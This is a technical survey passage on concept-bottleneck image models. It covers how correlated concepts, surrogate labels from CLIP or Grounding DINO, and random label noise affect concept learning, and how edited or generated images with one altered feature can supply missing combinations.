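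A network can learn to predict one concept from another even when every label is correct. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, assigned 43 concepts to the 43 classes of a collection of German traffic signs. Stop signs all look alike, so copying the same labels to every image of one causes few errors. But the octagonal shape and the word "stop" appear only on stop signs, so a network can predict both concepts from either one.

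### Correlated concepts

Heidemann and colleagues also trained a network on the 112 CUB concepts and then edited the bill out of a photograph. The network still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It did so for two of the three even when the whole head was missing.

One way to find out how often a network uses one concept as a proxy for another is to split the test images for each pair of concepts into those with exactly one of the two and those with both or neither. A proxy gives the wrong answer in the first group and the right answer in the second. For strongly correlated pairs in CUB, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, accuracy was clearly lower in the first group. However, this test cannot detect a network that recognises the species and infers the concepts from it, because the species determines both labels in both groups.

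They studied the effect more closely with computer-generated scenes, each containing two to four solid shapes drawn from six kinds. They varied how often two of these kinds, the torus (a ring) and the icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces), appeared together in the training scenes, then tested each network on scenes where all the shapes appeared independently. Accuracy on the torus stayed high throughout, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and at lower correlations when there was less training data. An ordinary test set, with the same correlation as the training set, did not reveal the problem.

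When the correlation was 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The network had apparently learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. When cubes were paired with spheres, by contrast, both became hard to recognise, at 66.1% and 78.4%. Linking cubes to cones also reduced accuracy on cylinders, which were not part of the pair, to 80.7%. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that cubes and cylinders share visual features, which the network no longer learned properly once it could use cones to predict cubes. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder score by 18.3 points, which supports this explanation.

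To correct for correlated pairs, they gave more weight to the loss on images with exactly one of the two concepts. If each concept appears in half of the images, the share of such images is (1 − correlation) / 2, which is 6% at a correlation of 0.88. A weight of 12 raises these images' share of the total weight from 6% to about 43%.

| Concept (correlated with) | Correlation | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, with extra weight |
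|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere (torus) | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube (cone) | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere (torus) | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube (cone) | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

Weighting recovers only part of the loss, and it cannot help at a correlation of 1, where no image has just one of the two concepts. Edited images can supply the missing combinations. Each network in these tests learned a single concept from data with one correlated pair, whereas CUB has 119 pairs with a correlation above 0.6. Weighting would also not fix species-wide labels, because a species detector predicts the labels of the heavily weighted images correctly.

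### Labels from a different set of images

Another option is to learn concept directions from a dataset that already has concept labels, then apply them to the task's images. A popular choice is Broden, which combines several labelled collections, including ADE20k and Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ADE20k and Pascal gave very different vectors for the same concepts. They also used each dataset to explain the same scene classifier. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. The researchers recommend choosing a dataset that resembles the classifier's training images.

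Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse how misleading such a mismatch can be. They call a concept projection (the mapping from a frozen network's activations to concept outputs) faithful if it has the lowest average loss on the task's own images, J<sub>task</sub>, among all mappings of the allowed kind. If a concept is not linearly encoded, the best linear projection therefore still counts as faithful, even if it is often wrong.

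Training on a separate dataset minimises the average loss there, J<sub>aux</sub>, instead. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, a known theorem about learning from one dataset and testing on another gives the bound

J<sub>task</sub> ≤ J<sub>aux</sub> + d/2 + sampling error + error of the best shared projection

Here d measures how much the two sets of images differ for projections of this kind. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of projections, between how often the pair disagrees on one set and how often it disagrees on the other. The sampling error shrinks as the datasets grow. The last term is the lowest combined error that a single projection can achieve on the two sets.

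Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate d by training a classifier to tell from the activations which set an image belongs to. If its error rate is e, then d is roughly 2(1 − 2e). A classifier that guesses at random has an error rate of 0.5, which gives d = 0. With an error rate of 0.4, d is 0.4, so the bound allows 20 percentage points more error on the task than on the concept dataset, plus the last two terms. If the classifier is always right, d/2 is 1 and the bound is uninformative, since the error cannot exceed 1. The estimate is practical because it requires no concept labels for the task.

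They treat the last term as negligible because "striped" means the same in both datasets, but a shared meaning does not guarantee that a single weighted sum of the activations works for both. Sonthalia and colleagues found that directions often fail to transfer, which suggests that there may be no such sum.

Even so, the estimate was useful for ranking datasets. Its correlation with the actual change in error was above 0.9 on the drawn shapes of Elements, where four sets of images were paired in every way. For CUB and Broden the correlation was above 0.85, although two collections allow only four pairings.

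### Labels from vision-language models

Surrogate labels avoid this mismatch because a vision-language model, which relates images to text, can label the task's own images. CLIP scores how similar an image is to a phrase such as "blue crown". Grounding DINO draws boxes around things that match the phrase, and the label is "present" if at least one box has a high enough confidence score. Researchers can also ask a model such as LLaVA whether an image contains the concept.

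*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with the human ones. The table lists precision (the share of labels given that are right), then recall (the share of true cases that were labelled), averaged over concepts.

| Labels from | Shapes3D (rendered objects) | CelebA (faces) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
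| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The models labelled the simplest images worst. Debole and colleagues think this is because the models had seen few such artificial images in training, since the models surely know ordinary colours and shapes. All three models are small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best models could do today. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better but noted that their cost discourages people from using them.

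Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* that CLIP tends to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts, so a mostly red bird with black wings may get a high score for "red wings". On CUB, a bottleneck built on CLIP's scores identified 75.8% of the birds correctly, but its concept accuracy was 24.4%. They must have used a strict measure of concept accuracy, because most attributes are absent from most birds, and answering "absent" every time would match far more than a quarter of the yes-or-no labels.

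Concept directions can even be found without labelling images. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) trained a linear layer to map a network's activations for an image to CLIP's activations for the same image. CLIP represents text in the same space, so its vector for a phrase such as "red food" can serve as a concept direction for the other network. The resulting scores for 28 attributes of everyday objects and animals had an average AUC of 0.8. A linear classifier trained on these scores got 93.8% of the classes right, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attributes. The gap is suspiciously small for such imperfect scores, which suggests that they contain class information beyond the attributes.

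### When label errors cancel out

Schmalwasser and colleagues also derive a condition under which wrong labels do no harm. It applies to a linear projection on a frozen network. Let c′ be the label used in training, c the true label and p the concept output. As with the joint loss, the gradient for the projection's weights is (p − c′)a, and training ends when its average over all images is 0. At that point, the average gradient for the true labels is

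average of (p − c)a = average of (p − c′)a + average of (c′ − c)a = average of (c′ − c)a

The weights are therefore also best for the true labels only if the label errors, c′ − c, average to 0 when multiplied by each activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues write that this holds if the errors are unrelated to the activations, and they conclude that random mistakes can cancel out but systematic ones do not.

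One of their examples is a model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Suppose that half of the photographs show water and 20% show boats, all of them on water. The model then mislabels the 30% of photographs that show water but no boat. A projection trained on these labels learns to detect water. If the same share of errors were random, it could still learn to detect boats.

The conclusion about random errors is right, but it does not follow from the condition. Suppose that each label has the same chance r of being flipped. If the concept is absent, the label is 1 with probability r, so the average error is +r. If it is present, the average error is −r. The errors thus depend on the concept, and if the activations encode the concept, the errors are correlated with the activations too. When half of the images show the concept,

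average of (c′ − c)a = (r/2) × (average a without the concept − average a with it)

This is 0 only if the two averages are equal, which we would not expect at a layer that encodes the concept linearly.

Random flips are harmless for another reason. If each label is flipped with probability r, the projection should learn a probability of r instead of 0 for images without the concept, and 1 − r instead of 1 for images with it. As long as r is below 0.5, the threshold of 0.5 still lies between these two targets, so the yes-or-no answers stay the same and only the confidence shrinks. The targets are 0.25 and 0.75 with 25% flips, and 0.4 and 0.6 with 40% flips. Above 50%, the answers reverse.

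When a projection is fitted by squared error, randomly flipping a fraction r of the labels multiplies the covariance between each activation and the label by 1 − 2r, and the fitted weights shrink by the same factor. With 25% flips and enough data, the weight vector is half as long but points in the same direction. With the logistic loss, the direction may change slightly, because a logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, while the probability of a positive label after 25% flips stays between 0.25 and 0.75.

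So the mistakes cancel out in the decisions, as Schmalwasser and colleagues say, but not in the gradient. The resulting projection is not quite faithful by their definition, because more confident outputs would reduce the true loss. They report that correlations between random errors and activations effectively vanished in their tests. By the calculation above, however, an activation's correlation with the errors should be √r times its correlation with the concept, with the sign reversed. At r = 0.25, that is half as strong. Perhaps most single activations correlate with a concept too weakly for this to be noticeable. The correlation would vanish completely if they had ignored the sign of the errors, since the labels are flipped at random.

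The argument also holds only if errors in both directions are fairly rare. If a labeller randomly misses 60% of blue crowns and never marks one that isn't there, the target for a blue crown is 0.4, and the projection learns to predict "absent" every time. Weighting some labels more heavily can have a similar effect. Koh and colleagues gave "present" labels in CUB about nine times the weight of "absent" ones, because they are rarer. With that weighting, if 20% of labels were flipped at random, the target for an absent concept would be (9 × 0.2) / (9 × 0.2 + 0.8), or 0.69, which is above the threshold, so the projection would predict "present".

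### The Elements experiment

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested these ideas on Elements, where the true concepts are known. They trained a network on images with several objects, froze it, and used it for a task with 36 classes and one object per image. They then learned concept projections from different images or labels. They predicted classes from the concept outputs using either a trained classifier or a fixed rule that is correct for the true concepts.

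| Images and labels used for the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
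| Task images, 25% of labels flipped | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, but its accuracy is not evidence about the concepts, because it could learn to extract the class from whatever the outputs contained, even from random projections. The fixed rule could not learn in this way, so testing with it revealed that the projection learned from visually different images captured the concepts poorly, although that projection had been 98% accurate on images like those it was trained on.

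The results for flipped labels agree with the calculation. The projection matched 98% of the true labels and 75% of its own flawed labels, and 75% is what a perfect detector would match if a quarter of those labels were wrong. The CLIP labels led to much worse results, although the projection matched 79% of them. This is good evidence that the kind of error matters more than how well a projection fits its labels.

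Concept accuracy can mislead too. With labels from Grounding DINO it was 85%, but the fixed rule got only 4% of the classes right, barely more than the 2.8% expected from guessing. An object lacks most of the concepts, so a projection can score well by usually predicting "absent", and Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts in these drawings. With images in which all the objects shared a concept, concept accuracy was only 70%, but the concept vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, and the fixed rule got 99% of the classes right. The directions were probably good and only the thresholds were wrong, because several striped objects produce a stronger signal than one.

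Cosine similarity is also an unreliable guide. It was only 0.02 for the flipped labels, despite the 98% accuracy. Many directions may separate these simple images equally well, and different fitting procedures can produce different ones.

Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking surrogate labels by the average correlation between their errors and the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best, with 0.142, followed by CLIP with 0.152 and DINOv3 with 0.155. These differences are tiny, and the fixed rule gives a very different order, with Grounding DINO last. The measure also requires true labels for at least a sample of images.

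### Random errors in a fully trained network

The calculation for random flips assumes plenty of data and a concept that is easy to read from frozen activations. Without these conditions, random errors can be very harmful. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped concept and class labels at random and trained whole bottleneck models on them.

| Share of labels flipped | CUB concepts | CUB species | AwA2 concepts | AwA2 animals |
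|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as flipping both kinds.

Only about a fifth of the 112 concept labels on CUB are "present", so answering "absent" every time would score about 80%, and the concept accuracy of 85.4% is only about five percentage points better. Accuracy fell to 39.6% on about 23% of the concepts and stayed at 98.6% on the rest. The low-accuracy group is about as large as the share of "present" labels, which suggests that it consists largely of the concepts a bird actually has, and that the network had learned to answer "absent" by default. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the class prediction were all in this group.

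Rare concepts are especially vulnerable to label errors. If 5% of birds have a concept and 40% of the labels flip, only about 7% of the "present" labels are correct. With enough photographs, a network could still learn the concept, because birds that have it would be labelled "present" more often than birds that don't, but CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels more easily than a small linear projection can.

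Replacing the concept outputs with their true values after training did not undo the harm from label errors. When Park and colleagues did this for every concept, the model trained on clean labels identified 99.8% of the birds, but the one trained with 40% of labels flipped identified only 53.1%. Its class head had learned from bad concept outputs and was also unreliable. A training method that favors weights where small changes have little effect on the loss helped somewhat. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%.

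### Adding a few human labels

Surrogate labels can be combined with a small number of human ones. Selvaraj and colleagues added a linear layer to CLIP and trained it with human concept labels for a few images of each class, while also rewarding similar concept scores for images of the same class. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.4% to 63.5%, and class accuracy from 75.8% to 81.5%. But rewarding similar scores within a class also encourages the network to detect the class.

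Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, used human labels for only 340 images and no surrogate labels. They predicted each concept from the activations of a frozen CLIP network using a Gaussian process, which relies most on the labelled images closest to the new one and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They used this uncertainty to choose which concepts to have labelled next. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the concepts. In the last column, the concepts are seven types of skin lesion.

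| Concept labels used in training | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, all images | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Surrogate, from CLIP | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Surrogate, from Grounding DINO | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Human, 340 images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Human, 340 images, Gaussian process | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

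The method beat both kinds of surrogate label on every dataset. The result for CUB is the least convincing, because a random 340 photographs would cover about four fifths of the 200 species. If all photographs of a species share the same labels, recognising the species may again be enough to do well. The faces are a better test, because the only classes are male and female, which cannot determine 39 concepts such as glasses and hair colour. On the faces, the 340 labelled images raised the score from 0.58 with CLIP's labels to 0.69, just over half the way to the score with human labels for all 25,000 training images.

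## Making and labelling images with one altered feature

If every jay in the training images has a blue crown and no other bird does, a network cannot learn to tell a blue crown from a jay, even with perfect human labels. Researchers can alter images to supply the missing combinations, which are jays without blue crowns and other birds with them. They change one feature, such as the colour of the crown, and then change only the concept label for that feature. The new label is called an altered-feature label.

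Suppose a training set contains 500 jays, all with blue crowns, and 500 other birds, none with a blue crown. A network that detects jays and ignores crowns gets all 1,000 labels for "blue crown" right. A researcher then adds 100 jays with crowns edited to yellow and 100 other birds with crowns edited to blue.

| Images | Number | Label for "blue crown" | Jay detector | Crown detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
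| Jays, unedited | 500 | Present | Right | Right |
| Other birds, unedited | 500 | Absent | Right | Right |
| Jays, crown edited to yellow | 100 | Absent | Wrong | Right |
| Other birds, crown edited to blue | 100 | Present | Wrong | Right |

The jay detector is now right on 1,000 of 1,200 images (83%), and the crown detector is still right on all of them. The concept loss also separates the two. A jay detector can do no better than to output 5/6 for jays and 1/6 for other birds, which gives an average loss of

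−(5/6) log(5/6) − (1/6) log(1/6) ≈ 0.45

After the edits, only a crown detector can bring the loss close to 0, whereas before them a detector for another feature could do so too, and training did not favour either one.

Both kinds of edit are necessary. If the yellow-crowned jays were the only edited images, a network could learn to predict a blue crown for any jay without yellow on its head. It would fit all 1,100 labels but miss blue crowns on every other species.

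Whether to keep the class label is a separate choice. If the edited bird is still labelled "blue jay", the class loss trains the network to classify birds without blue crowns as jays, so the class decision may depend less on the crown. To avoid this, a researcher can use the edited images only for the concept loss.

Unedited photographs rarely provide pairs that differ in only one feature, so Sonthalia and colleagues had to use approximate pairs. An edited image differs from its original only in the altered feature, unless the editing method changes something else.

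### Planted marks

The easiest alteration is to paste a mark onto the image. The program that adds the mark also records it, so the label is always right. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) did this while training two networks of the same design to recognise species in photographs of North American birds. For the first network, they put a 20-by-20-pixel pink square at a random place in 70% of the photographs of one species, the common eider. For the second, they put the square in half of the photographs of every species, so that it didn't help to tell species apart.

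They then added the square to every test photograph of an eider and cut the photographs into patches, only some of which contained the square. In the first network, they found a pattern of activations that was strong for patches with the square. They tried to predict its strength from a weighted sum of the second network's activations, but the correlation between the predicted and actual strength was about zero. The correlation was high for two other patterns. Both networks got about 34% of the species right, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

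The second network had received images with the square far more often than the first, but encoding the square would not have reduced its class loss. A visible feature may therefore leave little trace in the activations if encoding it does not help reduce the training loss. With a concept label for the square, encoding it would help, even if the square had nothing to do with the class. The result does not prove that the second network had lost the square completely. A probe trained to detect the square might have found a weak trace, as Hermann and Lampinen's probes did for colours and shapes irrelevant to the class.

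Researchers often add marks to medical images to imitate accidental ones, such as hospital tags. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes adding noise or a square to photographs of skin lesions and to chest x-rays. The added feature is associated with one class in the training images but is equally common in both classes in the test images. The share of altered images can be small. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to only 1% of their melanoma photographs and brightened 20% of the hand x-rays in one age group.

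But a pasted square is much easier to learn than crown colour, because it looks the same every time and is not part of the bird. A network that learns to detect the square may still fail to learn crown colour.

### Rendered birds with exchangeable parts

Computer graphics make it possible to alter a part of the object itself. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings for a cartoon bird, which gives

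4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 combinations

They picked 50 of these at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. For each image, the program adds the species' parts to a neutral body, places random objects in the background, and varies the lighting and viewpoint. It can then render the same scene without the beak or with a different one. All the parts attach to the body, so removing one never leaves another floating.

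If a network is trained only on complete birds, its output might change when a bird's tail is removed simply because the training set had no birds without tails. Hesse and colleagues therefore included birds with missing parts in the training set. They labelled each of these birds with every species that has all the remaining parts, giving each species equal probability. If two species differ only in their tails, a bird of either species with its tail removed gets a target of one half for each.

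Such ties should be uncommon. With 50 species drawn at random from 2,592 combinations, a bird that loses its tail still matches only one species about 86% of the time. In those cases the class target stays the same, and the network learns to recognise the species without the tail.

In FunnyBirds images with no parts missing, the species determines every part, as it does in the species-wide labels of CUB. Images with missing parts weaken this link, and exchanging parts can break it, because 2,542 of the combinations belong to no species. Pahde and colleagues defined ten new classes, each by a single part, and chose all the other parts at random, so their network could not infer the defining part from the rest of the bird.

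A weakness of these images is that the birds look nothing like real ones. Hesse and colleagues tried textured parts and photographic backgrounds, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. This reduces the concern about backgrounds, but the parts still come from a short list, whereas real blue crowns vary in shade and shape.

### Generating a jay with a yellow crown

Researchers alter realistic pictures with generative models, most often diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. At each step, a network guided by a text prompt predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program removes some of that noise.

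The simplest method is to ask for what you want. When Bader and colleagues asked the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev for a blue jay with a yellow crown, they got an ordinary blue jay. To build their SUB dataset, they developed a method called tied diffusion guidance, which generates a second picture alongside the first. The prompt for this guide picture asks for something easier, such as any bird with a yellow crown. Both pictures start from the same noise, and each step goes as follows:

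1. The network predicts the noise in each picture, using that picture's own prompt.
2. The program compares the two predictions number by number.
3. Where they differ least, it replaces both with their average. Elsewhere, each picture keeps its own prediction.
4. It removes the predicted noise from each picture.

Suppose the predictions for four numbers are (0.2, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9) for the jay and (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, −0.6) for the guide. If the program ties half of the numbers, it averages the jay's and the guide's predictions for each of the first two, and the jay's prediction becomes (0.3, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9).

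The tied share η shrinks as the pictures take shape. If t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), then η is 1 while t is above t<sub>max</sub>, 0 when it is below t<sub>min</sub>, and in between

η = ((t − t<sub>min</sub>) / (t<sub>max</sub> − t<sub>min</sub>))<sup>k</sup>

For colours, Bader and colleagues set t<sub>max</sub> to 0.9, t<sub>min</sub> to 0.2 and k to 10. The program then ties all the numbers until t = 0.9, 48% of them at 0.85, 21% at 0.8 and only 0.1% at 0.55. The two pictures are identical at first but soon diverge. This probably works because the early steps determine the layout and the main areas of colour, so the jay starts with a yellow patch on its head that its own prompt would not have produced.

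Shapes and patterns were harder to change than colours, so Bader and colleagues named a particular species for the guide picture, such as a song sparrow for a cone-shaped beak. For patterns, they also kept the two pictures fully tied for longer, until t = 0.6.

The program discards the guide picture at the end, leaving a new picture of a jay but no matching picture of the same bird with a blue crown. The feature is altered relative to the usual look of the species, not to a particular photograph. SUB therefore provides images for testing concept outputs but no before-and-after pairs.

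### Filtering by a model and by people

Even with tied guidance, some pictures did not show the new attribute, while others had changed in the wrong place or had not changed meaningfully. Bader and colleagues therefore filtered at every stage. They first generated 20 pictures of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a separate bird classifier recognised in all 20. They then kept 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, identified in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy.

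This left 1,485 combinations of a species and a new attribute. They generated 500 pictures of each combination and gave InternVL a multiple-choice question about the attribute in each picture. Among the pictures with a correct answer, they kept the 50 with the highest confidence. They dropped combinations with fewer than 50 correct answers, and 831 combinations remained.

People then looked at 40 random pictures for each attribute and judged whether each picture showed the new attribute and whether the bird otherwise differed much from its species. Bader and colleagues dropped every attribute with less than 90% clear approval, along with combinations in which too much else had changed. The final dataset has 38,400 pictures, about 5% of those they must have generated, and covers 768 combinations drawn from 33 species and 32 attributes.

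By the reviewers' ratings, 98.9% of the labels for the new attributes are correct. In CUB, workers marked the same attributes as present in only 57.5% of the photographs of species that are supposed to have them. The figure for SUB is slightly inflated because the same ratings helped decide which attributes to keep. In a separate check, volunteers picked the intended attribute 94.0% of the time. Keeping the most confident answers favours pictures in which the attribute is obvious, so SUB may be easier than real photographs in that respect. Even so, most concept models missed the new attributes.

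Editing an existing photograph would give true pairs. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes how to train an image-editing model to change as little as possible. Each training instruction specifies one edit: adding, removing, moving or replacing an object, changing its appearance, or changing what an animal is doing. An instruction to change appearance must name the object, the attribute and the new value, as in "change the crown's colour to yellow". A researcher could take the altered-feature label directly from such an instruction if the model made that change and no other.

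### Edits that change too much

Suppose the editor in the crown example also recolours the wings in 80% of the edits, and that originally all the jays had blue wings and none of the other birds did. A wing detector would then match the crown label in 160 of the 200 edited images, and in 1,160 of all 1,200 images (97%). If the editor always recoloured both, a wing detector would match every label, and training on the edits would not favour a crown detector over a wing detector.

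Editors make such mistakes because they learn from datasets with the same correlations. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that when an earlier method made young faces look old, it gave some women dark patches on their chins, because older men in the photographs often had beards. In the same collection of celebrity faces, blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy make-up. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that some older editors change hair colour and gender together.

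Their own editor changes a photograph's activations in a frozen network. It moves them along a single direction until their value along that direction reaches the highest or lowest found in a set of ordinary images, and a diffusion model then turns the result back into a picture. This keeps that one value realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that the edited activations as a whole resemble those of any real photograph. The edit also changes any other feature that the direction encodes. For example, the "necktie" direction that Erogullari and colleagues started from also added moustaches.

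Unwanted changes can also come from the way diffusion models follow instructions. An unguided edit is often too weak, so researchers strengthen the description c with a guidance weight ω. The model then produces pictures x with a probability proportional to

p(x) × p(c | x)<sup>ω</sup>

If c describes several attributes, a single weight strengthens all of them. For example, raising the weight to make a smiling woman look older also makes her smile more. Suppose two candidate pictures are otherwise equally likely, but p(smiling | x) is 0.9 for one with a broad smile and 0.6 for one with a faint smile. With a weight of 1, the picture with the broad smile is 1.5 times as likely as the other. With a weight of 3, it is 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as likely.

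Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, call this attribute amplification. They give each group of attributes its own weight, so age can have a weight of 3 while the smile keeps a weight of 1. This reduced unwanted changes in photographs and medical images. However, someone has to list the attributes beforehand and decide which should stay fixed, and the method cannot prevent unwanted changes to features that are not listed. It also assumes that the groups are independent given the image.

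*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a concept bottleneck into a diffusion model so that a user can switch a concept on or off. A mask confines the change to the most relevant parts of the image. The edit is also meant to respect correlations between features, which makes sense for showing realistically what would have changed a prediction. This is a drawback for altered-feature labels, because the aim there is to produce combinations of features that the data lack.

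A simple way to check that an edit changed only the intended feature is to subtract one picture from the other. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes comparing the edited picture with the generator's reconstruction of the original, and averaging the absolute difference over the three colour channels at each pixel. Using the reconstruction keeps small reconstruction errors from counting as edits. If the difference map for "yellow crown" shows changes on the wings, the researcher should discard the picture or correct the wing label too.

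### Using altered images in training

The most direct way to use the altered images is to add them to the training set and apply the ordinary concept loss. A planted mark can have its own concept label. For example, a researcher could put a pink square in half of the images, regardless of class, and train a concept output for "pink square". The labels would be exact and the square would have no natural correlates, so this would be a clean way to study how a concept loss affects the activations.

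Pairs allow a further penalty. If an edit changes only concept j between images x and x′, all the other concept outputs should agree:

L<sub>pair</sub> = sum over concepts i other than j of (p<sub>i</sub>(x) − p<sub>i</sub>(x′))²

Suppose that editing an image of a jay to give it a yellow crown lowers the network's output for "blue wings" from 0.9 to 0.6. The penalty for that output is 0.3², or 0.09, and training pushes the two values together. This requires no labels for the other concepts, but the edit must change only the crown. If it also changed the wings, the penalty would penalize the network for a correct change in its output.

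*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies a penalty of this type to class scores. If D is the distance between the scores of two images, the penalty is D² when the images have the same class and max(ε − D, 0)² otherwise. A red 7 edited to be green is still a 7, so the penalty pulls the scores of the two images together. Images of different digits are penalised only when their scores are less than ε apart.

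### Experiments on training

There is less evidence about training on altered images than about testing with them. SUB has so far been used only as a test set, and *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses edited images to locate a concept in the picture, not to teach the concept. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which a vision-language model counted vehicle axles in 48 driving scenes. It was right 69.0% of the time on the originals and 34.5% on the edited versions, though some of the extra errors may come from flawed edits. The initial training loss was four times as high on the edited versions, so they provide a strong training signal. However, the study did not establish that training on them makes the model more faithful.

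Most training experiments use class labels, although some of the classes could equally well be concepts. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, trained a generator with separate parts for an object's shape, its texture and the background. The shape part produces a mask m that is near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere, and the program combines this with the texture f and the background b:

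image = m × f + (1 − m) × b

Each part receives its own class label, so the generator can produce an ostrich with a strawberry's texture in front of an underwater scene.

The first experiment used handwritten digits. In at least 90% of training images, the digit and its background had colours or textures associated with that digit. In the test images, the colours or textures were random, so only the shape identified the digit.

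| Training images | One colour | Two colours | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Originals and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Originals and recombined images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The middle row is a control, and it shows that extra generated images helped little unless they contained new combinations.

For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger trained a network with three heads and gave each head the label of one factor. For the strawberry-textured ostrich, the shape head's label is "ostrich" and the texture head's is "strawberry". This experiment comes closest of these to training concept heads on altered-feature labels. When shape and texture suggested different classes, an ordinary network followed the shape in 21% of cases, the shape head in 55% and the texture head in 17%. The labels therefore affected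 what the heads relied on, but even the shape head followed the texture almost half the time. The three-headed network as a whole depended less on the background. Replacing backgrounds from the same class with random ones lowered its accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for the ordinary network. The three-headed network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. Sauer and Geiger also acknowledge that the recombined pictures are less realistic than those of the generator they started from.

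Recombination removes only the correlations that someone thought to break. Reddy and colleagues made a harder set of digits, in which 0 to 4 were also thin and 5 to 9 were thick. On coloured digits of this kind, Sauer and Geiger's method scored 42%, while a network trained without altered images scored 46%. This may be because thickness is part of the shape, so changing the colour doesn't break the link between thickness and digit. Reddy and colleagues trained a generator to change one chosen attribute at a time and reached 66%. On two other sets with the same link, they improved accuracy from 43% to 92% and from 28% to 78%.

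They also trained a detector for blond hair, which is both a concept and a class. Only about 4% of the men in the photographs are blond, so a detector can do well by associating blond hair with women. They edited pictures of men who weren't blond to give them blond hair, added 10,000 of these to the training data, labelled as blond, and tested the detector on real blond men. Its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.6%. This is encouraging, but every test image showed blond hair, so accuracy would also have risen if the detector had just become more likely to label any image as blond. Testing it on dark-haired men would help to rule this out.

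Bender and colleagues instead alter the feature that the classifier should ignore. They edit images until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the edit changed the right feature. If it changed only a misleading one, they add the edited image to the training set with its original label. In one test, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a square, and the brightness of the background predicted the answer in 98% of the training images. After training on 800 edited images, the classifier had a "gain" of 77% on a balanced test. Gain appears to mean the share of errors removed, since they describe an improvement from 96.4% to 97.2% as a gain of 21.6%. Another editing method achieved a gain of 91% but took about 50 seconds per image, while theirs made about 48 images a second.

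The teacher in the squares test was another classifier, trained without the misleading correlation. Such a classifier is rarely available for real problems. In a test on ImageNet photographs of railway cars, however, one of the researchers acted as the teacher. He looked at before-and-after pairs and marked a direction for railway tracks as misleading, and one round of training produced the improvement from 96.4% to 97.2%.

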